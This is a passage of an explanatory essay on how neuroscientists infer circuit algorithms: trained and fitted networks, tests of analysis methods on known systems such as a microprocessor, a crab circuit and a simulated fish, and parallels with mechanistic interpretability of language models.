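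The main objection is that a faithful copy need not explain anything. Suppose someone copied the click-counting device wire by wire without knowing how it worked. The copy would report the correct side after any train of clicks, and would make the same mistakes as the original if one of its stores were wiped. It would meet the demands for predictions about new inputs and perturbations, but the person who copied it still wouldn't know whether it kept one running difference or two separate counts.

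That objection is correct, but a simulation would make the remaining work much easier. In a simulation, a researcher can read every quantity at every moment, return to exactly the same state repeatedly and silence any combination of cells. Lappalainen and colleagues, for example, compared models that had learned different solutions and traced the difference to Mi4 and Mi9. The more serious worry is that researchers will mistake a simulation for a faithful copy because it behaves well, as the worm in a fly's body did, and then work out an algorithm that no animal uses.

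## Artificial networks as models of brain circuits

Most artificial networks that neuroscientists compare with brains don't use a wiring diagram. Many are task-trained: researchers start with random connections and adjust them until the network performs a task well. Because this training uses no recordings, any resemblance to a brain's activity is a finding. Other networks are data-fitted, which means researchers adjust them until they reproduce recorded activity. A resemblance to those recordings is expected, so only predictions about new stimuli, animals or perturbations count as evidence.

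A task-trained network can show that a mechanism is sufficient for a task, and sometimes reveals one that nobody had thought of, but it can't show that the brain uses that mechanism. According to *Artificial neural networks for neuroscientists* (2020), models of vision usually learn to classify large collections of images, while models of decisions and movement usually learn the same laboratory task as the animals. Ghosh and Butler (2026), in *Normative and neural network models of multisensory integration*, observe that researchers generally judge network models by how well they do the task rather than how well they fit data. Task performance is a weak test of whether a model works like the brain, because many mechanisms can do the same task.

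### Ignoring the irrelevant evidence

*Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex* (Mante, Sussillo and colleagues, 2013) describes the best-known task-trained network in research on decisions. Two monkeys judged moving dots much like those in the LIP experiments, but the dots were also mostly red or mostly green. A cue told the monkeys whether to report the motion or the colour, so the same dots could require opposite answers. The usual explanation for this flexibility was that the brain filters out the irrelevant feature before it reaches the areas that make the decision.

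The researchers recorded 388 single neurons and 1,014 small clusters of neurons in and around the frontal eye field, mostly in separate sessions, and combined them into one population. Strong motion that the monkeys were supposed to ignore changed the population's activity more than moderate motion they were supposed to judge, but the strong motion had almost no effect on their choices. Filtering before the signal reached this area therefore could not explain how the monkeys ignored it.

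To look for another explanation, the researchers trained a recurrent network, whose units feed back onto one another. It received noisy motion and colour signals and a context signal, and had to output +1 or −1 at the end. They searched for its fixed points, the patterns of activity that stay the same when the sensory inputs are off. In each context the fixed points lay roughly along a line, forming a line attractor, which is like the fly's ring but with two ends. The network's position along the line recorded the evidence so far, and the ends corresponded to the two choices.

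A brief pulse of motion or colour pushed the activity partly along the line and partly away from it. The activity then settled back onto the line at a point that depended on the context. In a simplified version, *x* is the position on the line, and *m* and *c* hold the latest motion and colour signals, which fade to zero. A motion pulse adds 1 to both *x* and *m*, and a colour pulse adds 1 to both *x* and *c*. As each signal fades, it adds its value to *x* if it is relevant in the current context and subtracts its value if it is not.

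| Context | Pulse | *x* just after the pulse | *x* after settling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion | Motion | 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Motion | Colour | 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Colour | Motion | 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Colour | Colour | 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 |

The weights on *x*, *m* and *c* that give the final position form the selection vector, which is (1, 1, −1) in the motion context and (1, −1, 1) in the colour context. The context signal changes how the network responds to the inputs but doesn't change the inputs themselves.

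The network's activity resembled the monkeys' in most respects, although the sensory signals faded during each trial in the monkeys and persisted in the network. The colour signals in one monkey were ambiguous, and Mante and colleagues could not rule out early filtering of colour in that animal.

### Rats that solve the task in different ways

The resemblance was weaker evidence for the selection vector than it had seemed. In *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*, Pagan, Tang and colleagues (2024) trained rats on a similar task with pulses of sound. Each pulse came from the left or right and had a high or low pitch. In some blocks of trials the rats had to report which side had more pulses, and in others which pitch was more common.

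If **i** is the change in activity that a pulse causes and **s** is the selection vector, the pulse's final effect on the position along the line is **s** · **i**, the sum of the products of their matching entries. The difference that context makes is

Δ(**s** · **i**) = **s̄** · Δ**i** + Δ**s** · **ī**

where Δ is the difference between the relevant and irrelevant contexts and a bar marks the average of the two. Context can therefore change the input, the selection vector or both. A change in the input can be along the line, with an immediate effect, or in another direction, with an effect that appears only as the activity settles. In the simplified network, all three solutions lead to the same final positions:

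| What context changes | Just after a pulse (relevant / irrelevant) | After settling (relevant / irrelevant) |
|---|---|---|
| Input along the line | 2 / 0 | 2 / 0 |
| Input in another direction | 1 / 1 | 2 / 0 |
| Selection vector | 1 / 1 | 2 / 0 |

Most of the 1,000 networks that Pagan and colleagues trained relied on the selection vector, as Mante's had. But the researchers could also construct networks with any mixture of the three solutions, and all of these did the task and produced average activity much like the animals'. The mathematical approximation in the 2013 analysis also could not have detected changes in the input to that kind of network.

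Recordings from seven rats showed that context changed the effect of a pulse almost at once in some animals and gradually in others. The speed could even differ between pitch and location in the same rat. The researchers predicted that this would affect behaviour. If the change is gradual, it has no time to build up when a pulse comes just before the decision, so context should make less difference to late pulses than to early ones. The neural and behavioural measures had the predicted negative correlation (−0.73, where the two slopes should have opposite signs), even though the researchers calculated them from different pulses. This is good evidence, though it comes from only 14 pairs of measurements.

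The experiment could not distinguish a change in the selection vector from a change in input away from the line. Models fitted to monkey recordings leave a similar uncertainty. In Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024), *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, a model in which context changed the internal dynamics performed as well as one in which context subtly changed the inputs.

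An account based only on the selection vector may therefore fail the requirement that an algorithm hold across individuals. The rats seem to share a more general strategy of accumulating evidence along a line and giving the relevant feature more influence. Researchers who train a network and find one solution may have learned more about the training method than about the animals.

### Finding a small circuit in a large network

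The selection vector describes how activity moves, but not which connections cause the movement. To look for those connections, Langdon and Engel (2025), in *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*, trained a network of 50 units on the motion and colour task, then fitted a "latent circuit" of eight nodes to its activity and choices. Two nodes represented the contexts, four the sensory signals and two the choices.

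The small circuit reproduced 96 per cent of the variance in the large network's activity, and each of its context nodes inhibited the sensory nodes for the irrelevant feature. To test this mechanism, the researchers weakened the pattern of connections in the large network that corresponded to the inhibition of colour in the motion context. Colour then began to influence the network's choices, as expected from the small circuit. They repeated the fitting with 200 trained networks and found some version of this inhibition in all of them. The networks they analysed also had a selection vector, so the two accounts can describe the same mechanism at different levels.

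When they fitted the same kind of circuit to Mante's recordings, they found that signals for the irrelevant feature were clearly suppressed, although Mante had found little suppression in the same data. The data contain both patterns, and which one an analysis finds depends on the combinations of neurons it selects. Removing the connections between the nodes made the suppression much weaker.

Langdon and Engel argue that the suppressed signals are the ones that matter for behaviour. In the monkeys, suppression was weaker on error trials. They tested the idea directly in an artificial network by fitting a linear decoder for motion and stimulating the network along the pattern the decoder used. This hardly changed the network's choices, but stimulating along the latent circuit's motion pattern did. The decoder's pattern carried motion information that the network didn't use. The case for the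 monkeys is weaker, because nobody has tried this kind of stimulation in them and the latent circuit captured only 11 and 7 per cent of the total variance in the two animals' recordings.

### Networks that predict visual cortex

Researchers who study vision rarely have a small task like this, so they train networks to name the objects in photographs. Yamins and colleagues (2014) compared such networks with neurons in the monkey's inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system. They predicted each neuron's response from a weighted sum of the network's units, fitted on some images and tested on others. Networks that recognised objects better also predicted the neurons better. The best network explained nearly half of the variance in the neurons' responses that was consistent across repeated showings of an image. Its last layer best predicted inferior temporal cortex, and a middle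 layer best predicted V4, an earlier area.

Improvements in object recognition have since stopped bringing better predictions of neural responses. Linsley and colleagues (2023) reported that the most accurate recent networks predicted responses in inferior temporal cortex less well than some older ones. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024) trained more than 600 networks and found that predictions of people's behaviour kept improving as networks got larger, but predictions of neural responses levelled off.

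Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019) gave these models a harder test. They used a network to design images that should excite chosen sites in monkey V4 as strongly as possible, as Walker and colleagues did for mouse V1. The images looked like abstract textures, and the chosen sites responded to them on average about 40 per cent more strongly than to natural images. For most sites, the researchers also found an image that drove that site while keeping its neighbours fairly quiet.

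In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, Bowers and colleagues argued that good predictions do not show that a network works like a visual system. Features of natural images tend to occur together, so a model can use the wrong feature and still predict well. Suppose a neuron responds only to an object's shape, a model responds only to its texture, and each feature has two equally common values. If shape and texture match in 90 per cent of the images, the correlation between them is 0.8, and the model explains 64 per cent of the neuron's variance, but it explains none of the variance in images that combine shapes and textures at random.

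Geirhos and colleagues (2019) showed networks and people a picture of a cat with the skin of an elephant. The networks tended to label it an elephant, whereas people labeled it a cat.

In defence of deep networks, Golan and colleagues argued that they are a language for stating hypotheses, so the failure of one network counts only against that network. DiCarlo and colleagues replied that a model must be able to process any image before it can explain vision, and that psychological experiments can be added to the tests it has to pass. Newer networks also rely less on texture. Dehghani and colleagues (2023) reported that when shape and texture conflicted in a picture, a very large network chose shape 87 per cent of the time, compared with 96 per cent for people.

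Bowers and colleagues are right that a prediction score on natural images can't show which features a neuron uses. The synthesised images partly address this problem, because they separate many features that usually occur together. But an image designed to produce the largest response can change shape, texture and contrast at once. An experiment that changes one of these at a time would test the model's mechanism more directly.

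### A digital twin of mouse visual cortex

The digital twin by Eric Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) is a network fitted to data, including about 900 minutes of recordings from eight mice watching videos, mostly film clips. One part of the network, shared by all the mice, turns the video into a set of features. A separate part, fitted to each neuron, determines which features and which part of the screen that neuron responds to. The network also takes into account the mouse's eye movements, pupil size and running.

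The network predicted responses to new videos better than earlier networks of its kind. To model a new mouse, the researchers kept the part shared across mice and fitted only the part for the individual neurons, which needed much less data than training from scratch. The network's predictions also extended to noise patterns and moving dots. The values fitted for each neuron helped to predict that neuron's anatomical type.

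The twin's steps also need explaining, so it is more useful as a source of measurements and hypotheses than as an explanation of visual cortex. For example, Ding and colleagues used it to separate what each MICrONS neuron responds to from where on the screen it responds. This let them compare each property with the wiring.

An earlier network from some of the same researchers led to a causal explanation. Franke and colleagues (2022) found that their model's neurons became more sensitive to ultraviolet light when the mouse was active and its pupils were wide. Experiments in mice confirmed the shift and showed that dilating the pupils with a drug was enough to cause it.

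### Do trained networks grow grid cells?

In 2018, Cueva and Wei, and separately Banino and colleagues, reported that networks trained to track position developed units that fired in grid-like patterns. This suggested that grid cells are a natural solution to the task. Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete disputed this in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022). They trained thousands of networks with different settings and found that most learned to track position, but few developed grid-like patterns.

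The main reason was how modellers encoded the position that the networks had to output. In many studies, the network had to activate simulated place cells, whose responses the modeller had designed. Grids appeared reliably when each place cell had an excitatory centre and an inhibitory surround of suitable width, but not when it had a simple bump of excitation. The size of these fields also set the spacing of the grid, so the spacing was not a prediction. When the researchers made the place cells more realistic by varying the sizes of their fields, the grids tended to disappear.

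In *When and why grid cells appear or do not appear in trained path integrators*, Sorscher and colleagues replied that their earlier theory had already specified the conditions for grids, and that grids appeared in the new simulations exactly when those conditions held. A surround makes very broad patterns less useful for reporting position and favours waves of one length. If firing rates also can't be negative, the best way to combine these waves is usually a triangular grid.

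The reply successfully defends the theory, but it also confirms that tracking position is not enough to produce grids. This leaves open why the brain should meet the other conditions. Dorrell and colleagues (2023) tried to explain this without simulated place cells. They required that movements update the activity in a consistent way, that different places produce different activity, and that firing be non-negative and limited in energy. Grid patterns emerged from these requirements.

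### When a single neuron reveals the algorithm

Non-negative firing and limited energy are also central to Whittington and Dorrell's argument that single neurons can reveal an algorithm. Ordinarily, single neurons need not reveal it, because two networks can behave identically while representing the same variables differently. One network might hold two variables in two separate neurons, while another mixes them across both neurons and undoes the mixing through its connections to the next layer.

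Mixing variables uses more energy, though, if firing rates can't be negative. Suppose two variables, *a* and *b*, vary independently and evenly between 0 and 10. If one neuron fires at *a* spikes per second and another at *b*, together they average 10 spikes per second. A mixed code might use (*a* + *b*)/√2 and (*b* − *a*)/√2, which preserves the same information and overall variation. The difference can be as low as about −7.1, so its neuron needs a baseline of 7.1 spikes per second to keep its rate from going negative. Each neuron then averages about 7.1 spikes per second, for a total of about 14.1. A brain that saves energy should therefore give each variable its own neuron.

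The result depends on which combinations of the variables occur. If the possible pairs form a diamond, *a* and *b* are never extreme together, and *b* is always 5 when *a* is 0 or 10. The mixed neurons can then use lower baselines, so their total falls to 7.1, while separate neurons still need 10. The same biological limits can therefore favour separate neurons in one task and mixed ones in another.

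In this example the constraints change only how a network stores the variables. Whittington and Dorrell use the exclusive-or task from Jarvis and colleagues to argue that constraints can also determine the algorithm. The task's inputs have an extra coordinate that indicates the class directly, with a value of +Δ for one class and −Δ for the other. The constraints favor the network with the smaller sum of squared connection strengths. This sum is 4/Δ for a network that uses the extra coordinate and 8/√(2 + Δ²) for one that uses a separate neuron for each point. The sums are 4 and 4.6 when Δ is 1, and 8 and 5.3 when Δ is 0.5. They are equal when Δ is √(2/3), or about 0.82, so the constraints favor the extra coordinate above that value and separate neurons below it.

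Jarvis and colleagues had found the same crossover, but theirs occurs because the networks learn whichever solution is faster to learn. Researchers can therefore tell from the neurons which algorithm the network uses, but not whether energy or learning speed led to it.

Whittington and Dorrell admit that the thesis remains unproven, because testing it requires knowing both what a circuit computes and how. They tentatively guess that dendrites, ion channels, spiking and oscillations usually matter less to the algorithm.

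Some evidence from decision-making is hard to reconcile with the argument that a task and its constraints determine how a circuit solves it. Most of the neurons recorded in Mante's monkeys responded to mixtures of motion and colour, even though the two signals varied independently, which seems to favour separate neurons. Pagan's rats differed in how they selected evidence, despite having the same kind of brain and performing the same task. The argument may still hold for circuits like the fly's compass, where the task and constraints leave few good solutions.

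## Testing neuroscience's methods on systems already understood

Nobody knows the correct account of most brain circuits, so researchers can't check their methods' results against it. They can, however, test the methods on a system whose workings (the ground truth) they already know. If a method gives a convincing but wrong account of that system, similar accounts of brains need more caution, though less so if the system breaks an assumption that brains satisfy. A correct account is weaker evidence, because a method that works on a simple machine may still fail on a brain.

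### A microprocessor as a laboratory animal

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) studied a simulation of the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I computer. Engineers had photographed the chip through a microscope and traced the connections between its 3,510 transistors, which act as switches. The simulation gave the state of every transistor as the chip started the video games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

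Engineers know exactly how this chip works. It reads an instruction from memory, and a decoder turns the instruction into signals that switch other parts on or off. Registers hold numbers, and an arithmetic unit adds or subtracts them. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, each made of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether neuroscience's standard analyses would lead towards this description.

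The first analysis used an algorithm to sort the transistors in one region of the chip into types by their connections. Some of the types matched actual roles, such as holding a value or inverting a signal. But the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the algorithm's groups did not show how the parts work together.

Next they disabled each transistor in turn, by forcing it to stay on, and checked whether each game still drew its first frame.

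| Games that failed | Transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one too many.) Transistors belong to general-purpose circuits such as adders, so none is specialised for a particular game, although a neuroscientist might conclude that 186 of them are. The games probably use different operations while starting up. If only *Donkey Kong* subtracted before its first frame, the transistors needed for subtraction would seem specific to *Donkey Kong*, even though any other game that subtracted later would need them too.

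To measure tuning curves, Jonas and Kording treated each switch from off to on as a spike and compared each transistor's spike rate with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, but none of the five they present is directly involved in setting it. They think the tuning probably reflects differences between stages of the game.

Although pairs of transistors were only weakly correlated, a model that treated 64 transistors as independent badly mispredicted how often many of them switched together. Neuroscientists find the same combination in neurons. It is a poor clue to how the neurons interact, though it is often treated as one, because weak correlations add up in any large group. Among 64 similar units with an average correlation of 0.05, the variance in how many are active at once is about four times what it would be if they were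 independent.

Activity averaged within regions of the chip looked much like brain recordings, with a different rhythm in each region. The particular frequencies were by-products of the computation and revealed little about how information moved.

The researchers then used these regional signals to look for causes. Granger causality, a method from economics, tests whether the past of signal X helps to predict signal Y better than Y's own past does:

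*G* = ln(error without X's past / error with X's past)

If including X reduces the error from 10 to 8, *G* is about 0.22. If X doesn't help, *G* is zero. On the chip, the method got some links right and others wrong:

| Link | Result of the analysis | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder to status bits | Found | Real |
| Registers to accumulator | Found | Real |
| Between the two parts of the decoder | Found in *Donkey Kong* | They work independently |
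| Accumulator to registers | Missing in *Pitfall* | Real |

The accumulator is a register that holds the results of arithmetic. Granger causality can miss real links or show false ones because it measures prediction, and one part of the chip can help to predict another without acting on it.

Finally, they reduced the activity of all 3,510 transistors to six patterns and compared these with 25 known signals. One pattern followed the chip's clock, and another followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Both matches were correct, but they don't reveal what the chip reads, writes or calculates. In a brain, researchers would usually take such a match as a sign that the variable matters to how the brain works. The method was also linear, although transistors interact nonlinearly, and it could not find parts within parts.

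### Is a processor a fair test?

The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski called the comparison "provocative, but misleading" in Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*. One common objection is that a processor's behaviour depends on its stored program, and the same transistors can run any game. This explains why no transistors are specific to *Donkey Kong*, but it doesn't excuse the methods, because Jonas and Kording were looking for registers and adders, which are the same whatever program the chip runs. Still, tuning curves should be more informative in a circuit like the fly's compass, where the wiring is specialised for one job. Jonas and Kording accept that tuning curves are arguably better justified in brains, but warn that the apparent specialisation of brain areas may be an illusion.

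Brains also tolerate damage much better than chips. For 44 per cent of the transistors, disabling just one stopped all three games, whereas losing one neuron rarely stops a behaviour. NeuWrite West's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* notes that brain lesions tend to alter behaviour subtly. It describes how Vladimirov and colleagues (2018) destroyed small groups of neurons in larval zebrafish. After damage to one area thought to be important for swimming, the fish swam more often. We therefore cannot infer anything about brains from the proportions in the lesion table. But resilience also makes lesions harder to interpret, as Jonas and Kording point out, because other regions can take over. The monkeys that recovered after LIP was silenced are an example.

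Critics can also fairly say that starting up three games is a poor experiment. Neuro4ML, an online course, suggests studying the transistors only while a player tries to move left, and disabling several at once. The first suggestion needs a working game controller, which the simulation lacked. Jonas and Kording agree that lesions would have been more meaningful if the chip had repeated a single operation, but they argue that neuroscientists have the same problem, since even a simple laboratory task involves attention, perception and movement. That is true of experiments in which a monkey judges moving dots, but less true of those that flash two spots at a single motion-detecting cell in a fly.

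A skilled experimenter might have done better. NeuWrite West proposes varying the voltage on one transistor to learn what it does, then moving up to logic gates and adders, and finally combining the results with the wiring diagram. This would probably work on the chip, but it would be harder in a brain because, as NeuWrite West concedes, nobody knows what the brain's modules are or whether it has a similar hierarchy.

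This last objection limits the study most. Jonas and Kording applied standard analyses without a hypothesis about the algorithm. They didn't test the approach that worked for motion detection in the fly, where researchers measured something for which rival algorithms implied different results. The study gives strong reason not to expect large datasets alone to reveal an algorithm, but it is little evidence against experiments designed to choose between algorithms. Jonas and Kording say they could have searched for adders if they had known that processors contain them.

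### False connections in a crab

The circuit that drives a crab's stomach muscles is a more lifelike test because it consists of real neurons with known connections. *Functional connectivity in a rhythmic inhibitory circuit using Granger causality* (Kispersky, Gutierrez and Marder, 2011) applied Granger causality to recordings of the circuit's three groups of neurons, PD, LP and PY, which fire in that order and then repeat. The method correctly found the links from PD to LP and from LP to PY, but in all four crabs it also found a link from PY to PD, where there is no synapse.

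The regular rhythm seems to cause the false link. PD always fires at a predictable time after PY, so PY's past activity helps predict PD's even though PY doesn't drive PD. When the researchers simulated three neurons with the same pattern of connections but irregular firing, the false link disappeared.

Kispersky and colleagues then tested whether Granger causality could at least measure the strength of synapses that did exist. They simulated 12 versions of the circuit at seven temperatures each, giving 84 cases with widely varying properties. Synaptic strength explained at most 5 per cent of the variance in the Granger values. They think the properties of the receiving cells probably compensated for differences between synapses. Granger causality measures only the combined effect of synapse and cell, and a weak synapse onto an excitable cell can have the same effect as a strong one onto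 a less excitable cell, which is another case of degeneracy.

In *Robustness and fault tolerance make brains harder to study*, Srinivasan and Stevens (2011) expect the problem to be worse in vertebrates because vertebrate circuits contain more redundant neurons. If they are right, the resilience that critics cite to defend brain research would make this method less reliable in brains. But the regular rhythm explains the false link from PY to PD better than redundancy does.

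Failures on known circuits can also lead to better methods. *Estimating Transfer Entropy in Continuous Time Between Neural Spike Trains* (2021) tested a measure on a simulation of the crab's circuit. Unlike standard Granger causality, the measure doesn't assume linear relationships. It correctly identified which neurons were connected in the simulation, but it could still fail on recordings from living crabs.

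### A simulated zebrafish

Larval zebrafish turn and swim to follow a moving scene. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski, 2026) used a simulation of this behaviour to test whether a model that predicts neural activity well has also found the right connections. The simulated fish has a body, eyes and a circuit based on real zebrafish. The researchers recorded 36 of its neural units under four patterns of motion and set one pattern aside.

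A language model wrote programs to predict the units' activity, and a search procedure repeatedly improved the ones that scored best. In one search, the programs could take any form. In the other, the language model also received an outline of the circuit, including which connections exist between two visual areas, but not their strength or whether they are excitatory or inhibitory. The table compares the best-scoring model from each search. Activity ranges from 0 to 1, and the bottom row shows how far each unit's influence on the others in the model differs from its true influence.

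| | Without the outline | With the outline |
|---|---|---|
| Error on familiar patterns of motion | 0.00005 | 0.00001 |
| Error on the new pattern | 0.13995 | 0.00027 |
| Error in the connections | 8.33 | 0.26 |

Both models were almost perfect on familiar patterns. But the model without the outline largely missed the connections from the first visual area to the second, and relied on connections within the second area that don't exist. The other model recovered the correct signs and relative strengths of the connections, though the outline had already specified which connections existed.

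The new pattern exposed the bad model, but a model can do fairly well on a new stimulus and still have the wrong mechanism. Among the 50 top-scoring models without the outline, the median error on the new pattern was only 0.008, while the median error in their connections was 7.58.

A model with the correct mechanism can also predict worse than one without it. When Lueckmann and colleagues ran the fish's true equations without visual input, the equations predicted activity less accurately than an average of the recent past did. Without input, the predicted activity fades to rest, whereas the moving scene kept the fish's activity going. Recordings from real brains nearly always miss some inputs, so ranking models by their prediction errors could reject the correct one.

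The conditions were also unusually good, because the researchers could record without noise every unit they were modelling. In the roundworm, models restricted to the known connections still fitted the recordings poorly.

### When most of the neurons are hidden

Experimenters usually record only a small fraction of a circuit. To test how much this matters, researchers train an artificial "student" network to reproduce the activity of an artificial "teacher" network whose mechanism they know. *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics* (Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2024) shows that a student trained on the activity of only some of the teacher's neurons can learn a different mechanism, such as one with attractors that the teacher doesn't have.

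For example, suppose hidden neurons pass a signal along a chain, and each one excites the same recorded neuron in turn. The recorded neuron stays active for a second after a brief stimulus. A model that contains only this neuron can reproduce that activity only if the neuron sustains it, so the neuron looks like a memory store when it is actually driven by a delay line. This matters because several groups have fitted networks to recordings and concluded that a brain area contains a line attractor.

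*Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025) argues mathematically that even someone who knew a circuit's equations might reconstruct its dynamics poorly from a very sparse sample of neurons. Sampling more neurons reduces the error.

Fitting can work under better conditions. In *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data* (2024), student networks fitted to noisy data from teacher networks recovered the teachers' dynamics, including an approximate ring attractor. But the teachers in these tests belonged to much the same family of networks as the students, and nobody knows in advance whether a brain circuit belongs to the family used to model it.

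*Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley* (2026) concludes that a model that recovers a system's hidden states hasn't necessarily recovered the rules by which they change. It tested models on the standard equations for how a neuron produces a spike, which include hidden variables for the state of the neuron's ion channels. The models learned from the injected current and the voltage alone.

### Testing the tools on artificial networks

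Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, proposed systematically testing each common tool, such as dimensionality reduction or tuning curves, on trained networks with different designs and tasks. These networks resemble brains more than a microprocessor does, and researchers can record and alter every unit. The approach would suit studies of brain rhythms and shared noise less well, because most artificial networks have neither.

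Lindsay would grade each result on four levels. The analysis finds nothing interpretable at the first level, offers some intuition but suggests no experiment at the second, and suggests a specific experiment at the third. A result reaches the fourth level if the experiment confirms the prediction. In her example, a network identifies handwritten digits in noisy images, and an analysis separates its activity into patterns related to the digit and patterns related to the noise. If the analysis is right, removing the noise patterns should make the network more accurate. She wants researchers to choose the tools and networks beforehand and publish every result, so that failures are reported too.

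Several earlier studies of this kind had found that a unit's selectivity is a poor guide to its importance for a network's performance. Later tests include the work on partial recording. Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) replaced the brain with known artificial networks and tested whether standard comparisons would identify the right one. The comparisons were unreliable, and their success depended partly on which images the researchers used.

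The proposal's main difficulty is that most trained networks have no agreed ground truth. Training sets the connections, and nobody knows in advance what algorithm will result. This is also the central problem in mechanistic interpretability. Lindsay considers the lack of ground truth an advantage, because researchers who know the answer may steer an analysis towards it, and networks designed by hand contain only the kinds of mechanism that people already expect.

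She is right about that bias, but a confirmed prediction is a weaker check than a known answer. Suppose researchers analyze the click-counting device, conclude that it stores a running difference, and predict that adding one to this store will tip a tied trial to the right. If the device actually keeps two counts, their intervention might add one to the right-hand count and still produce the predicted result. The analysis would then reach Lindsay's top level with the wrong algorithm. Researchers could catch the mistake with an experiment in which the two algorithms would produce different results, but they would first have to think of the second algorithm.

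## Lessons for understanding artificial neural networks

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find the internal features and steps by which a trained artificial network produces its outputs. They can measure everything in the network, but nobody wrote the algorithm it learned, so they have to infer it, much as neuroscientists do. Many of their methods have counterparts in neuroscience, and they have repeated some of neuroscience's mistakes.

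### The methods and their counterparts

Most of this work now concerns language models built as transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. Dozens of successive layers then add to the numbers in each list. Components called attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. The model predicts the next token from the last token's final list.

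A feature is a property that the network represents, such as "this text is in French". *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines features as directions in the space of the network's activity. Ideally each feature would have its own unit, but many units respond to several unrelated things, which is called polysemanticity.

One likely reason is that a network can represent more features than it has units, as long as few are active at once. Suppose two units represent three features, A, B and C, as arrows of length 1 pointing 120 degrees apart. To read a feature, a later unit multiplies the activity by that feature's arrow, entry by entry, and adds the results. If only A is active, the reading is 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C. If A and B are both active, each reads 0.5 and C reads −1. In both cases, setting negative readings to zero leaves only the active features. If all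 three are active, the arrows cancel and every reading is 0, the same as when no feature is active.

A sparse autoencoder is designed to undo this packing. It rebuilds the network's activity as a sum of learned directions, only a few of them active at once, much as Olshausen and Field's sparse code did with photographs.

| Method | What researchers do | Nearest counterpart in neuroscience |
|---|---|---|
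| Probe | Fit a simple decoder to internal activity | Decoder |
| Ablation | Set a unit, head or direction to zero or to its average | Lesion or silencing |
| Activation patching | Replace activity during one input with activity from another | Stimulation, but far more exact |
| Sparse autoencoder | Split activity into many rarely active features | Sparse coding |
| Circuit tracing | Estimate how features affect later features and the output | Connectome combined with measured effects |

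Hu and colleagues compared neuroscience with research on artificial neural networks and distinguished several inferences that researchers in both fields tend to conflate. They recommend treating the unit of explanation as a hypothesis. They also recommend gathering further evidence before concluding that a network uses information because it can be decoded, that a part has a particular role because it has an effect, or that knowing the parts' roles explains how they work together. These inferences also depend on the measurement. For example, Zhang and Nanda showed in 2024 that the results of activation patching can change with the choice of replacement input and the measure of success.

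### Choosing the unit of explanation

Early researchers of image networks looked for units that responded to one recognisable thing, as visual neuroscientists had done with neurons. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2019) describes a 2018 experiment that tested how much such units matter. Morcos and colleagues measured how strongly each unit preferred one class of image, then deleted units and recorded the drop in accuracy. A unit's selectivity hardly predicted its importance. Another group measured only the drop for the class most affected. By this measure, selective units mattered slightly more, with a correlation between selectivity and importance of about 0.22 in magnitude. Some selective units were critical for one class, but many were unimportant.

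Single units can still be the right thing to study. Bau and colleagues (2020) found units in an image-generating network that responded to trees, and switching them off removed trees from the pictures.

Many researchers later turned to sparse autoencoders, hoping their features would be a network's natural parts, but results since 2025 have weakened that hope. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same language model's activity, changing only the random starting values. For one large autoencoder, only about 30 per cent of the features recurred across training runs. Leask and colleagues (2025) found that a feature for Einstein could be broken down into features such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

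Hu and colleagues cite a more encouraging result from 2026, in which individual features differed between autoencoders but the subspaces they occupied were reproducible. It is therefore safer to claim that a network represents something in a certain subspace than to claim that it has a particular feature.

### Information that goes unused

Like decoders fitted to brains, probes can detect information that a network does not need for its task. Ravichander and colleagues (2021) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using data in which a grammatical property such as tense was no help. Probes could still read the property from the trained networks.

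The same year, Elazar and colleagues tested more directly whether BERT, an early language model, uses the information that probes can read from it. They fitted a probe for a property such as part of speech, deleted the direction it relied on, and repeated this until no linear probe could read the property. They then measured how much worse BERT became at predicting words. The original probe's accuracy did not indicate how much worse BERT would become. The deletion test is flawed too, because removing a direction that carries part of speech may also remove other information the model needs.

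Newer methods still have this problem. For example, in Langdon and Engel's 2025 experiment, stimulating a network along a decoder's pattern hardly changed the network's choices.

### Effects and roles

Ablating part of an artificial network can mislead researchers about what that part does, just as silencing a brain region can. Zebra finches, for example, lost their song after experimenters silenced a region that does not produce it. In language models, the more common problem is that later layers compensate for the ablated part immediately, without any relearning.

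Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single attention heads in several families of language models. They compared the fall in the correct token's score with the head's direct contribution to that score. The fall was generally smaller than the contribution, because later layers compensated for part of what was removed. This compensation varied greatly between texts and sometimes exceeded the contribution removed.

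Some of this repair happens because a transformer rescales its final activity to a standard size before it produces an output. Suppose the activity is 4 in the direction of the right answer and 3 in an unrelated direction. Its length is 5, so the right answer scores 4/5, or 0.8. If a head supplied 1.75 of the 4, ablating it would reduce the score to 2.25/5, or 0.45, if the length stayed the same. But the length also falls, to 3.75, so the score is 2.25/3.75, or 0.6. Rushing and Nanda found that rescaling could restore up to 30 per cent of a head's direct effect. So when ablating a head has a small effect, the head may still do a lot, and the network may have no backup for it.

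### From roles to an algorithm

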